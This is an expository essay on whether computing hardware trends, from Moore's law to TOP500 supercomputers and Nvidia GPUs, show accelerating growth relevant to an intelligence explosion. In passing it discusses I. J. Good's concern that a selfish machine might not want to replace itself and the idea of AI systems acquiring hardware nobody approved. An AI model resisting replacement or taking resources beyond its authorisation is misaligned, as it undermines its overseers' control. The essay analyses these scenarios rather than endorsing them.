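# Do Hardware Trends Show Runaway Growth in Computing Power?

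## The claim and what runaway growth would look like

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI, with each improvement making the next come faster. Researchers disagree about whether one is possible and what its early stages would look like. Part of the disagreement concerns hardware. AI systems run on chips, whose computing power (the number of arithmetic operations they can do per second) has grown since the 1960s. Some writers say the growth rate has been steady or is now falling, and conclude that hardware shows no sign of an explosion.

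*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, lists five limits on AI, the first of which is computing power. The essay argues that growth in processing power made modern AI possible, but that AI will not grow fast much beyond the point where chips match the human brain, because Moore's law is slowing down. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost.

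The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

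Three years earlier, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had sketched the same loop and made the role of hardware explicit. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could match a human baby, and for a small percentage more, the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good worried that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. In a note he explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which compares the speed with past progress but doesn't specify the shape of the growth curve.

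Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and in the 1965 paper he still thought it more probable than not within the twentieth century. Both dates have passed, but his argument concerns what follows once such a machine exists, so a late machine does not refute it. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it does not.

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, reported in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (April 1965) that the number of components on the most economical circuit was doubling about every year. He expected the rate to stay nearly constant for at least ten years, based on a line he had drawn through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*. Moore was forecasting progress by human engineers, whereas Good expected the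 rate to leap once machines took over the work.

### Constant and accelerating growth

Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine does each second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one calculation, such as multiplying two numbers that have a decimal point. FLOP/s measures speed, while the total amount of work is counted in FLOP. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day does about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

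People usually describe growth as either a percentage per year or a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every T years multiplies by 2^(1/T) each year, so it grows by 100 × (2^(1/T) − 1) per cent a year. Doubling every two years means growth of 41% a year, every 18 months 59%, every year 100%, and every six months 300%. For slow growth, dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years, so a quantity growing 1% a year doubles in about 70 years.

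A quantity x grows exponentially when its increase at every moment is proportional to its size:

dx/dt = gx

The solution is x(t) = x₀ exp(gt), where x₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, and x does not appear in it, so the fortieth doubling takes exactly as long as the first. (The g in the formula is a continuous rate. For a two-year doubling it is 0.347, which compounds to 41% over a year.)

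Growth is superexponential when the percentage itself rises. A simple case is

dx/dt = gx^(1+ε), with ε greater than 0.

Dividing both sides by x gives a growth rate of gx^ε, which rises with x. The solution is x(t) = (x₀^(−ε) − εgt)^(−1/ε), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(εg x₀^ε), when the bracket reaches zero. Until then, each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the formula can hold only until energy, materials or something else runs short. Superexponential growth does not always reach infinity in finite time. For example, the growth rate of exp(t²) rises forever, but exp(t²) is finite at every date.

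The table compares two series that both start at 1. The first doubles every two years. The second also takes two years to double at first, but each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.32 in the formula.

| Year | Constant doubling: level | Growth in the year | Shortening doublings: level | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 41% | 1.39 | 39% |
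| 2 | 2.00 | 41% | 2.00 | 44% |
| 3 | 2.83 | 41% | 3.03 | 51% |
| 4 | 4.00 | 41% | 4.89 | 61% |
| 5 | 5.66 | 41% | 8.61 | 76% |
| 6 | 8.00 | 41% | 17.2 | 100% |
| 7 | 11.3 | 41% | 42.1 | 144% |
| 8 | 16.0 | 41% | 148 | 252% |
| 9 | 22.6 | 41% | 1,277 | 761% |
| 10 | 32.0 | 41% | infinite | |

The shortening doublings take 2 years, 1.6 years, 1.28 years and so on, so the endless series of them takes 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 years in total. For the first three years, the two levels stay within about 7% of each other, and in the first year the series with shortening doublings grows more slowly. Anyone who could measure computing power only to within 10% would have trouble telling the two apart before the fourth year. The growth percentages are worth watching because they separate sooner than the levels do, although they are also noisier in real data.

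Gentler acceleration takes longer to detect. If each doubling takes only 5% less time than the last, the blow-up does not come until year 40. After a decade, the accelerating quantity has grown 49-fold and the steady one 32-fold. A change in how someone counts chips could easily produce a gap of that size.

### Three readings of the claim

Under these definitions, the claim that hardware shows no runaway growth can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

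- *Computing power is not growing exponentially.* On this reading the yearly percentage is falling, as it does when growth levels off into an S-curve. A roughly constant percentage, kept up over many doublings, would refute it, and so would a rising one. A slower rate does not establish it. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* cites a former Intel chief executive, who remarked in 2015 that the company's cadence was closer to two and a half years than two. A doubling time that settled at two and a half years would mean growth of 32% a year, which is slower than 41% and still exponential.
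- *The growth rate is not rising.* Someone who holds this can grant that computing power grows exponentially, even very fast. A run of doublings, each shorter than the last and too long a run to be a passing boom, would refute it. The figures alone would not reveal the cause. If companies spend more on chips every year, total computing power can accelerate with no AI designing anything, whereas Good's argument concerns acceleration that the machines bring about.
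- *The growth is not beyond human control.* This is "runaway" as in a runaway train. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credited Good with "the essence of the runaway" but thought he had not followed up its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would not be humankind's tool. (Good had added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.) No growth curve can settle this. The evidence against it would be owners or governments trying to slow chip production and failing, or AI systems acquiring and running hardware that nobody had approved. Very fast growth that people could stop if they chose would be no evidence against it at all.

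Most of the published argument is about whether the growth rate will rise.

### Felten and Walsh against the explosion

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, set out a sceptical case in January 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). In his first post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he disputes the term "singularity", which many writers use for the explosion. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a growth rate becomes infinite, which here would require doubling times that shrink to zero. Felten knew of no theoretical basis for expecting that, and he thought virtually nothing in nature or society grows superexponentially.

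That left exponential growth. In his second post for Princeton CITP, Felten argued that it does not imply an explosion. A savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. A high growth rate does not guarantee an explosion either. Felten took Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, which gives 33 doublings over fifty years, or roughly a ten-billion-fold gain. He wrote that this was a big deal but had not fundamentally changed human existence, and that its effects on society had come gradually.

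His explanation is that computing power is an input with diminishing returns. His example is chess, where the standard measure of skill is the Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should take 64% of the points. Computers' ratings had climbed in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years while both hardware and chess algorithms improved exponentially. Designing better machines may also have diminishing returns. If intelligence I improves at a rate proportional only to its logarithm, so that dI/dt = k log I, then after a time T it has grown roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

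In terms of the formulas above, the dispute is over whether the rate of improvement is proportional to log x, x or x^(1+ε), which would produce nearly linear growth, exponential growth or a blow-up, respectively. Good wrote "unquestionably" without arguing for any of these. Felten found the logarithmic case very plausible but did not claim to have proved it, and he concluded that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad has since similarly argued that the growth assumptions lack sufficient support.

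Felten's reasoning has a gap. His second post opens by treating faster-than-exponential growth as already ruled out, but his first post ruled out only growth to infinity and added that superexponential growth is rare. In a comment under the first post, Paul Christiano denied that it is rare, writing that human population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that growth rates cannot rise indefinitely and that output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but he considered it an open question whether growth could reach 10% or 100% a year before hitting limits. That seems the better question, since an explosion would need only a few dramatic rises in the growth rate, not growth to infinity.

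Felten's readers also objected to his use of Elo ratings as the measure, and he answered them in a third post for Princeton CITP. Anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential by exponentiating the measure, and turn it back by taking logarithms. Felten defended Elo as the natural scale, partly because chess officials had chosen it long before the debate about AI, but any claim that "intelligence" grows exponentially still depends on the choice of scale. This is much less of a problem for computing power, because FLOP/s is a count of operations per second. Hardware is therefore a cleaner place to look for acceleration than intelligence, although it is only an input to the intelligence Good was writing about.

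Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). His definition of the singularity is less demanding than Felten's. It is the point at which a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, quickly passing the human level by orders of magnitude. Walsh cited Moore's law as an exponential trend that had held, to show that exponential growth in AI is not far-fetched, and his argument did not rely on a hardware slowdown. He questioned whether faster hardware would make machines more intelligent, writing that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

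He rated among the strongest objections that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. As of 2016, deep learning had made computers far better at recognising speech, but better speech recognition had done nothing to improve deep learning, which advanced because people worked on it. AI systems have since begun to do some AI research, so the objection now needs new evidence.

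His argument from diminishing returns has held up better because it is arithmetic. If a machine's first improvement adds half its original intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the machine can keep improving forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence. Any process whose gains shrink fast enough has a ceiling like this. In the accelerating series in the table, each gain is a doubling and the waiting times shrink. If they shrink fast enough, there is a date by which the series must break down. The idea of self-improvement doesn't by itself determine which pattern a machine would follow.

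Walsh also argued that human intelligence is nothing special and so need not be a tipping point, that physics limits any thinking machine, and that some problems grow harder faster than any exponential gain in speed can match. He admitted that human intelligence may be nowhere near the limit, but saw little reason to think the limit lies far above it. A commenter on *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* agreed that AI progress would eventually flatten, but expected this to happen far above the human level. Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, though he thought people might have to program much of it painfully themselves.

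### An explosion after decades of steady growth

A defender of Good can accept a steady hardware record, because the feedback loop Good described starts only when machines can do the design work. Until then, the pace of hardware progress depends on the number of human engineers designing chips, their budgets and the difficulty of their problems. Good and Felten would both expect steady growth up to that point, so observing it doesn't favor either view.

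The change could also be gradual. Suppose human engineers alone would double computing power every two years indefinitely, and machines add 1% to that growth rate at first. The machines' contribution then rises by a quarter every time computing power doubles. The formula is dx/dt = gx(1 + 0.01x^ε), with ε again about 0.32. These numbers are invented for illustration. After 20 years the machines add only 10%, and the doubling time has fallen from just under 2 years to about 1.8, so an observer would have seen nearly steady exponential growth up to then. The doubling time is about 1.4 years after 30 years and 1 year after 35. In year 41 the formula gives infinite computing power.

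*Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten's fourth post, published by Princeton CITP, describes a curve that also starts flat. He imagined an AI system whose error rate on some task falls exponentially while the human rate stays constant. The system adds no value until it overtakes people. Its value then rises sharply and soon levels off as errors approach zero. Felten took this as a reason to expect a single jump in each task rather than a general explosion. Still, anyone judging the system by the value it created before it overtook people would have seen no growth.

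The reply also has a weakness, because it fits any steady trend. Someone could say that the savings account is about to take off. To be convincing, the reply needs separate evidence that AI has started to help design chips or AI systems, and that each round of improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier. In the gradual case, the doubling time also starts to shorten years before the end, so a long series without any shortening puts an upper limit on how much the machines can have contributed so far.

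## Transistor counts, clock speeds, energy use and supercomputers since 1965

A computer chip can gain transistors, run faster or use less energy per calculation, and a supercomputer can also contain more chips. These measures improved together for decades, but their rates of improvement then diverged, so whether progress looks strong or nearly finished depends largely on which measure is used.

### Transistor counts

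Moore's 1965 forecast was about cost. Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one, but only up to a point, because a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest in circuits with about 50 components. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make, and 65,000 by 1975.

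By 1975 Moore could check his forecast against real chips, and he concluded that complexity had "approximately doubled every year" (quoted by WikiChip). Smaller parts accounted for only some of this growth. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that the lines on a circuit had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 micrometres. Shrinking a pattern fivefold in both directions fits about 25 times as many structures into the same area. That is fewer than five doublings, while doubling every year would have required 14. The rest came from larger chips and what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness".

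Moore then lowered his forecast, expecting the yearly doubling to last until about 1980 and then slow to a doubling every two years. The Computer History Museum attributes the change to newer data that included more microprocessors, which pack components less densely than memory chips do. At the new rate, the number of components grows 32-fold in a decade instead of about 1,000-fold. This is the largest slowdown in the history of transistor counts, but exponential growth continued for decades after it.

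People often quote Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months. That figure comes from David House, an Intel executive, who forecast that chip performance would double at that rate because chips would have more transistors and faster ones. Felten's ten-billion-fold gain over fifty years uses House's rate. Doubling every two years gives 25 doublings in fifty years, or about a 34-million-fold gain.

The two-year rate has held up well over the long run. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, has 208 billion. That is 26.4 doublings in 53 years, or about one every two years. The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, with 104 billion transistors on each, while Nvidia's V100 of 2017 had 21.1 billion on a single piece. Between the V100 and the B200, the number of transistors per package doubled about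 every 2.1 years, but the number per piece of silicon doubled only about every three. Whether Moore's law has slowed therefore depends partly on whether a chip means the whole package or each piece of silicon.

Industry leaders disagree too. Microprocessor designers report that progress has fallen somewhat below Moore's pace since about 2010. In 2019 the manufacturers TSMC and Samsung still claimed to be keeping up. In 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered Moore's law dead, but Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, disagreed. The names of manufacturing generations (or "nodes") don't help settle the disagreement, because a name like "3 nanometres" no longer describes the size of any part of the transistor.

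The evidence for a slowdown is stronger on cost. The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing a silicon wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new generation doubles both the density and the cost of the wafer, the cost per transistor stays the same. Factories have become more expensive with each generation, and the cost of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns doubles about every four years. Milind Shah of Google presented figures in 2023 showing that the cost per transistor had been roughly flat since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. Manufacturers keep their real costs private, so this is an outside estimate. If it is right, the fall in component costs that Moore's law predicted stopped more than a decade ago, while the number of components kept rising.

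### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

A processor's circuits switch in time with a clock. The 4004's clock ticked 740,000 times a second. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion ticks a second, or 3.8 gigahertz (GHz), in 2004. Clock speeds had therefore grown by about 30% a year, doubling every 2.7 years. In 2024 Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts. From 2004 to 2024, top clock speeds grew by about 2.5% a year, a rate at which they would take about 28 years to double.

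Until the mid-2000s, making a transistor smaller also made it faster without making the chip hotter. Moore had noticed this in 1965. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* quotes him as writing that a smaller structure could run at higher speed "for the same power per unit area". Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM turned the observation into a design rule in 1974, and engineers call it Dennard scaling. Suppose they shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower its voltage by the same factor:

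1. The transistor takes up 1/k² of the area, so k² times as many fit on the chip.
2. Its capacitance, the amount of charge it holds per volt, falls to 1/k. With the voltage also at 1/k, the charge that has to move for it to switch falls to 1/k².
3. The current falls to 1/k. Moving 1/k² of the charge with 1/k of the current takes 1/k of the time, so the clock can run k times as fast.
4. The energy for one switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 1/k³.
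5. Power is energy per switch times switches per second. For each transistor it falls to 1/k³ × k, or 1/k².
6. The chip now has k² times as many transistors, each using 1/k² of the power, so the power per unit area stays the same.

With k at about 1.4, one generation of shrinking gave a chip twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, for the same heat, so it could do 2.8 times as much switching. With a new generation every two years, its switching capacity would double every 16 months, a little faster than House's forecast.

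The rule depends on lowering the voltage, and leakage current eventually limited how far designers could do that. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. If only the supply voltage is lowered, the transistor turns on weakly and slowly, so designers had to lower the threshold too. But a transistor still leaks some current below its threshold, and this leakage grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold falls. That rate depends on temperature and doesn't improve when the transistor shrinks. The insulating layer under the gate also became so thin that current leaked through it. For decades the leakage was too small to matter, but by about 2005 it added so much heat that designers could barely lower the voltage any further.

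Once the voltage is fixed, the energy per switch falls only to 1/k of its previous value. With k² times as many transistors switching k times as fast, the power per unit area rises by a factor of k², or doubles, in each generation. Even at the same clock speed, it rises by 40%. Designers therefore stopped raising clock speeds. The Next Platform (2019), a trade publication on high-end computing, dates the breakdown to between 2005 and 2007 and puts the practical limit at about 5 GHz, with few processors running much above 3.5 GHz.

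Each generation of chips still had more transistors, and chip makers used them to add cores, each of which is a processor in its own right. As The Next Platform explains, going from 2 to 4 GHz reliably doubles a program's speed, but going from two cores to four usually doesn't, because some steps have to wait for others. If a fraction p of the work can be split up, n cores finish the job 1/((1 − p) + p/n) times as fast as one core. With p at 90%, moving from two cores to four speeds the program up by 69%, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast as one. With p at 99.9%, the limit is 1,000 times. The end of faster clocks was therefore a serious loss for some programs and a minor one for others. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which many processors can do at once.

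### Energy per computation

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, reported in 2010 that computations per joule of energy had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century. The data fitted the trend closely and went back to vacuum-tube computers, so the trend is older than both the chip and Dennard's rule.

In 2016 Koomey and Samuel Naffziger reexamined the data and found that the doubling time for energy efficiency had lengthened from 1.57 years to about 2.6 years after 2000. Yearly growth fell from 56% to 31%, which reduced the gain over a decade from about 83-fold to about 14-fold. (Koomey gives 100-fold and 16-fold, using rounder doubling times of 1.5 and 2.5 years.)

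Transistor physics explains much of this. Under ideal Dennard scaling, the energy per switch falls by a factor of 2.8 every two years, so efficiency doubles every 16 months. When voltage stops falling, efficiency improves by a factor of only 1.4 every two years and takes four years to double. Koomey and Naffziger found a rate between the two, which suggests that designers made up part of the loss in other ways.

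The chip maker AMD reported far faster progress in 2020, saying that the energy efficiency of its laptop processors had risen 31.7-fold since 2014, a doubling every 1.2 years. Koomey reviewed the data and confirmed the gain, crediting better design and optimisation. Laptop processors sit idle much of the time, though, so designers can save a lot of energy during idle periods without reducing the energy each calculation uses. Koomey had pointed out that such savings would hide the slowdown for about a decade, after which the power used for active computation would dominate again.

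Supercomputers run close to full load, so they are a better test. China's Tianhe-2, the fastest in the world in 2013, reached 33.9 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s). It drew 17.8 megawatts, which Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, misprints as kilowatts. Germany's JUPITER, which joined the rankings in 2025, delivers 1,000 petaflop/s from 15.79 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). JUPITER does about 33 times as much work per joule, which is a doubling every 2.4 years. Two machines are too few to establish a trend, but the result is close to Koomey's later figure and shows no sign of a further slowdown. Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computation, but at a doubling every 2.6 years it would take several more decades to reach.

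### The TOP500 list

The TOP500 project has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. It ranks them by their speed on Linpack, a test in which a machine solves a large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Linpack suits some machines better than others, but Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, checked it against real scientific programs. Winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for such programs, ran at about half the Linpack speed of the top machine of their year. The winners' speed grew by 85% a year and the top machines' Linpack speed by 89%, so the trend did not depend on the test.

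Until 2008, the computing speed of the machines on the list grew by 91% a year, doubling every 13 months. Growth in the speed of the last-ranked machine then slowed to 55% a year, and growth in the average speed slowed similarly from 2013. Strohmaier and colleagues put the earlier rate at about 1,000-fold in 11 years and the later rate at about 100-fold over the same length of time.

They also traced the slowdown to the number of processor chips in each machine, using newly installed systems without vector processors or accelerators (specialised chips that do many calculations at once). That number grew by 29% a year up to 2008 and by only 7% a year afterwards. The performance of each chip grew by a steady 45% a year in both periods, because extra cores made up for stagnant clock speeds. Multiplying 1.45 by 1.07 gives 1.55, which matches the slower growth rate of 55% a year.

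In a 2019 talk reported by The Next Platform, Strohmaier instead blamed the end of Dennard scaling for the change, which he described as "a real clean break" between two stable exponentials. Companies own most of the machines at the bottom of the list and are sensitive to price, so they bought smaller systems or none at all when new ones disappointed them. National laboratories saved their budgets for an extra year or two and bought bigger machines, which delayed the slowdown in the total until 2013. The timing fits, but given the earlier finding of steady progress per chip, the end of Dennard scaling must have had this effect through price or power rather than through weaker chips.

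Electricity supply seems likely to limit the growth of supercomputers. Feldman noted that once a machine needs more power than its building can supply, the owner must construct a new building, wait for more efficient chips or rent computing elsewhere. The largest power draw on the TOP500 list rose about ninefold in the decade to 2017. It has since risen to 42 megawatts, so operators have found ways to supply more power, but few institutions can afford to.

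Feldman also wrote that the list had fallen behind Moore's law, which the TOP500's editors take to mean growth of 59% a year, House's rate of doubling every 18 months. But the list has roughly kept pace with Moore's own rate of doubling every two years, or 41% a year. The next table compares the June 2018 figures from slides by TOP500 (2018) with the November 2026 list, as Tom's Hardware reported it.

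| Linpack speed in petaflop/s | June 2018 | November 2026 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine | 122 | 2,198 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| All 500 together | 1,210 | 19,570 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| 500th machine | 0.716 | 2.857 | 18% | 4.2 years |

Growth at the bottom of the TOP500 list has slowed a second time, from 55% a year to 18%. The five fastest machines now supply 38% of the list's total performance, so a few purchases can noticeably change it. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the total rose from 14.99 to 18.73 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 1,000 petaflop/s) between November 2025 and June 2026. The performance of one new Chinese machine, LineShine, was equal to almost 60% of that rise. In the following six months, when no new machine entered the top ten, the total grew by only 4.4%.

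TOP500 (2026) counted 27 new systems in its November list, the fewest ever. Before 2012 a typical edition had about 190. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the organisers' explanation that growth has moved to "AI factories", the very large data centres of a few American companies. Tom's Hardware likewise concludes that most new hardware never reaches the list, and cites an estimate that the AI computing power added worldwide each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. The TOP500, once a fair sample of the world's largest computers, now tracks mainly scientific machines, whose owners have to compete with AI companies for parts. Its recent growth rate is therefore a poor measure of growth in computing power as a whole.

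The list is also a poor guide to memory performance. LineShine reaches 2,198 petaflop/s on Linpack but only 22, or 1% as much, on HPCG, a test that makes heavier demands on memory. Growth in FLOP/s overstates the gain for any program that spends most of its time waiting for data.

### Huebner and Modis on slowing progress

The physicists Jonathan Huebner and Theodore Modis argue that the pace of innovation has stopped rising and is now falling. Writers support this view partly by pointing out that clock speeds have levelled off, even though circuit density has continued to grow exponentially.

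They are right about the clocks. The plateau has lasted for two decades, it has a known physical cause, and programs that can't split up their work have suffered from it. The other measures have slowed as well:

| Measure | Earlier doubling time | When it changed | Later doubling time | Gain per decade, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1 year | 1975–1980 | 2 years | 1,000-fold, 32-fold |
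| Clock speed | 2.7 years | about 2005 | 27 years | 13-fold, 1.3-fold |
| Computations per joule | 1.57 years | about 2000 | 2.6 years | 83-fold, 14-fold |
| TOP500 total | 1.1 years | 2013 | 2.1 years | 650-fold, 28-fold |

None of the four measures has a doubling time that is getting shorter, so none shows accelerating growth. But only clock speed has levelled off. The other three still grow exponentially, though more slowly than before, and at the later rates each gains at least 14-fold in a decade.

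Clock speed is also a poor measure of computing power. LineShine, the fastest machine on the list, runs at 1.55 GHz, less than half the clock speed of the Pentium 4 of 2004. It has 13.8 million cores, and each does about 100 floating-point operations per clock cycle, calculated by dividing its Linpack speed by the number of cores and the clock rate.

The steady growth of 45% a year per processor chip is the most direct evidence against the argument, because it continued through the years when clock speeds stalled. If progress in computing had depended on clock speed, the growth rate should have dropped around 2005, but it didn't. When chip designers could no longer use smaller transistors to raise clock speeds, they found another way to use them, which took a good deal of invention.

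None of this refutes Huebner's broader thesis, and clock speeds can't confirm it either. His main evidence, published in 2005, was a count of important innovations per head of population, which he found had peaked in the nineteenth century. Chips can improve steadily while innovation per head falls if more and more people work on them, and the number of researchers behind Moore's law has grown enormously.

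A defender of Huebner and Modis could also object that parallel computing is partly a matter of spending, since buying twice as many chips doubles a machine's FLOP/s without any technical progress. The objection has some merit for the TOP500, where 29% yearly growth in chips per machine made technical progress before 2008 look faster than it was. By the same reasoning, though, the slowdown after 2008 came mostly from slower growth in the size of purchases. The objection is weaker for the extra cores on each chip, which came from packing more transistors into the same piece of silicon. Separating better technology from bigger budgets requires knowing what the computing power cost.

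## How much computing power a dollar buys

Price-performance is the computing power that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Analysts usually calculate it for a chip by dividing its peak FLOP/s by its purchase price. It is a better guide than transistor counts to what people can run, because anyone training a large AI model needs many chips, and their budget determines how many they can buy. If a new chip is twice as fast but costs twice as much, a given budget buys no more computing power than before. The total computing power bought is spending multiplied by price-performance.

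Economists often report the inverse of price-performance, the price of a fixed amount of computation. If that price falls by a fraction d each year, price-performance grows by a fraction 1/(1 − d) − 1 each year. A 25% fall in price therefore raises price-performance by 33%, and a 50% fall doubles it.

### Nordhaus's record since the nineteenth century

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest record. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compares 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to microprocessors, with a person working by hand. The unit of computing power is a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. For machines built before about 1944, Nordhaus measured how fast they added, since commercial machines did almost nothing else. For later machines he used a formula that also counts memory and the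 length of the numbers a machine handles, and for modern computers he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of demanding programs.

He then spread the cost of each machine over its working life, assuming a real interest rate of 10% a year, depreciation of 10% a year, and 2,000 hours of use a year (Coyle and Hampton, 2023, *Twenty-first century progress in computing*). On those assumptions, a $1,000 computer costs about $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour. Dividing that hourly cost by the number of computations the computer does in an hour gives the cost of each one.

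Nordhaus found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing, depending on the standard of comparison. Growth sped up sharply around the Second World War. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the study, puts the improvement in the century before the war at perhaps tenfold, or about 2.3% a year, which is a doubling every 30 years. For example, in a test that the calculator company Burroughs published in 1909, a clerk using the company's adding machine could add a column of figures in a sixth of the time he needed by hand.

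Nordhaus's 2002 figures imply far faster growth after 1945 than before. He estimated a gain by a factor of 1 trillion to 5 trillion since 1900, or 30–35% a year over the century. If no more than a factor of ten came before 1945, growth since then averaged 56–67% a year, a doubling every 1.4 to 1.6 years.

The series has weaknesses. The tasks change from adding up ledgers to running complex software, so Nordhaus had to link each period to the next with machines or formulas that cover both. He also left out the cost and contribution of software and data networks. But even a tenfold error would barely change a growth rate that compounds over half a century, and it could not remove the break.

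Coyle and Hampton extended the record to 2022 for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. They matched benchmark scores to chip prices and found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. Chips' speed on a single task improved more slowly after 2005, when clock speeds stalled, but the number of tasks they could complete in a given time kept growing at about the old rate until around 2015. These dates are approximate because the statistical model lets the growth rate change only in 2005 and 2015. Coyle and Hampton also argue that newer kinds of chip and rented "cloud" computing have kept the price of computing falling fast, so progress in computing as a whole may not have slowed with CPUs.

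### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the strongest claim for acceleration. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that the growth rate of computing power per dollar itself grows exponentially. He says that when one technology nears its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and that each replacement comes sooner than the last. Such growth would be superexponential but would not reach infinity at any date.

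His mathematical model has three quantities. V is computing power per dollar, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is spending on computation. He assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW, and that using computers adds to knowledge. If knowledge grows in proportion to V alone, then dW/dt = bV and

dV/dt = abV

This is ordinary exponential growth at the constant rate ab. To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds spending, so that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing power people buy:

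dV/dt = abNV

The growth rate is now abN, which rises whenever spending does. If spending grows 10% a year, a growth rate of 20% becomes 22% the next year and 24% the year after. This acceleration comes entirely from spending, so growth would settle at a constant rate if spending levelled off. The model doesn't require AI to design anything. It does assume that each unit of computation adds as much to knowledge as the last, however much people already know. Felten disputed this kind of assumption.

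Nordhaus's series partly supports Kurzweil. Growth was far faster in the late twentieth century than in the nineteenth, so one constant exponential does not fit the whole record. But the speedup came later than Kurzweil claimed. He held that computing power had doubled about every three years early in the twentieth century, which would have multiplied it about 10,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold gain in the entire century before World War II. Kurzweil's law predicts a growth rate that climbs steadily, but Nordhaus found one large jump, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones.

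The law also implies that growth should have continued to speed up. Kurzweil (2006) described the growth as "double exponential" and reported that price-performance was by then doubling every year. If he was right, it should have doubled at least 18 times between 2007 and 2025, a gain of at least 262,000-fold. CPUs have fallen well short of that, but by Kurzweil's reasoning, the growth should appear in the technology that took over from them.

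### AI chips from 2007 to 2025

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once and were first designed for drawing images. Nvidia sells more than 90% of the GPUs used in data centres. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre models, from the first in 2007 to the B300 of 2025, and fits an exponential curve to each measure.

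| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit FLOP/s | 51% | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit FLOP/s | 20–40% | 2.05–3.79 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Release price | 15% | 5.03 years |
| Rated power | 4.6% | 15 years |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 31% | 2.5 years |
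| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 9.2 years |

(Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. The number of bits is the precision with which the chip stores each number.)

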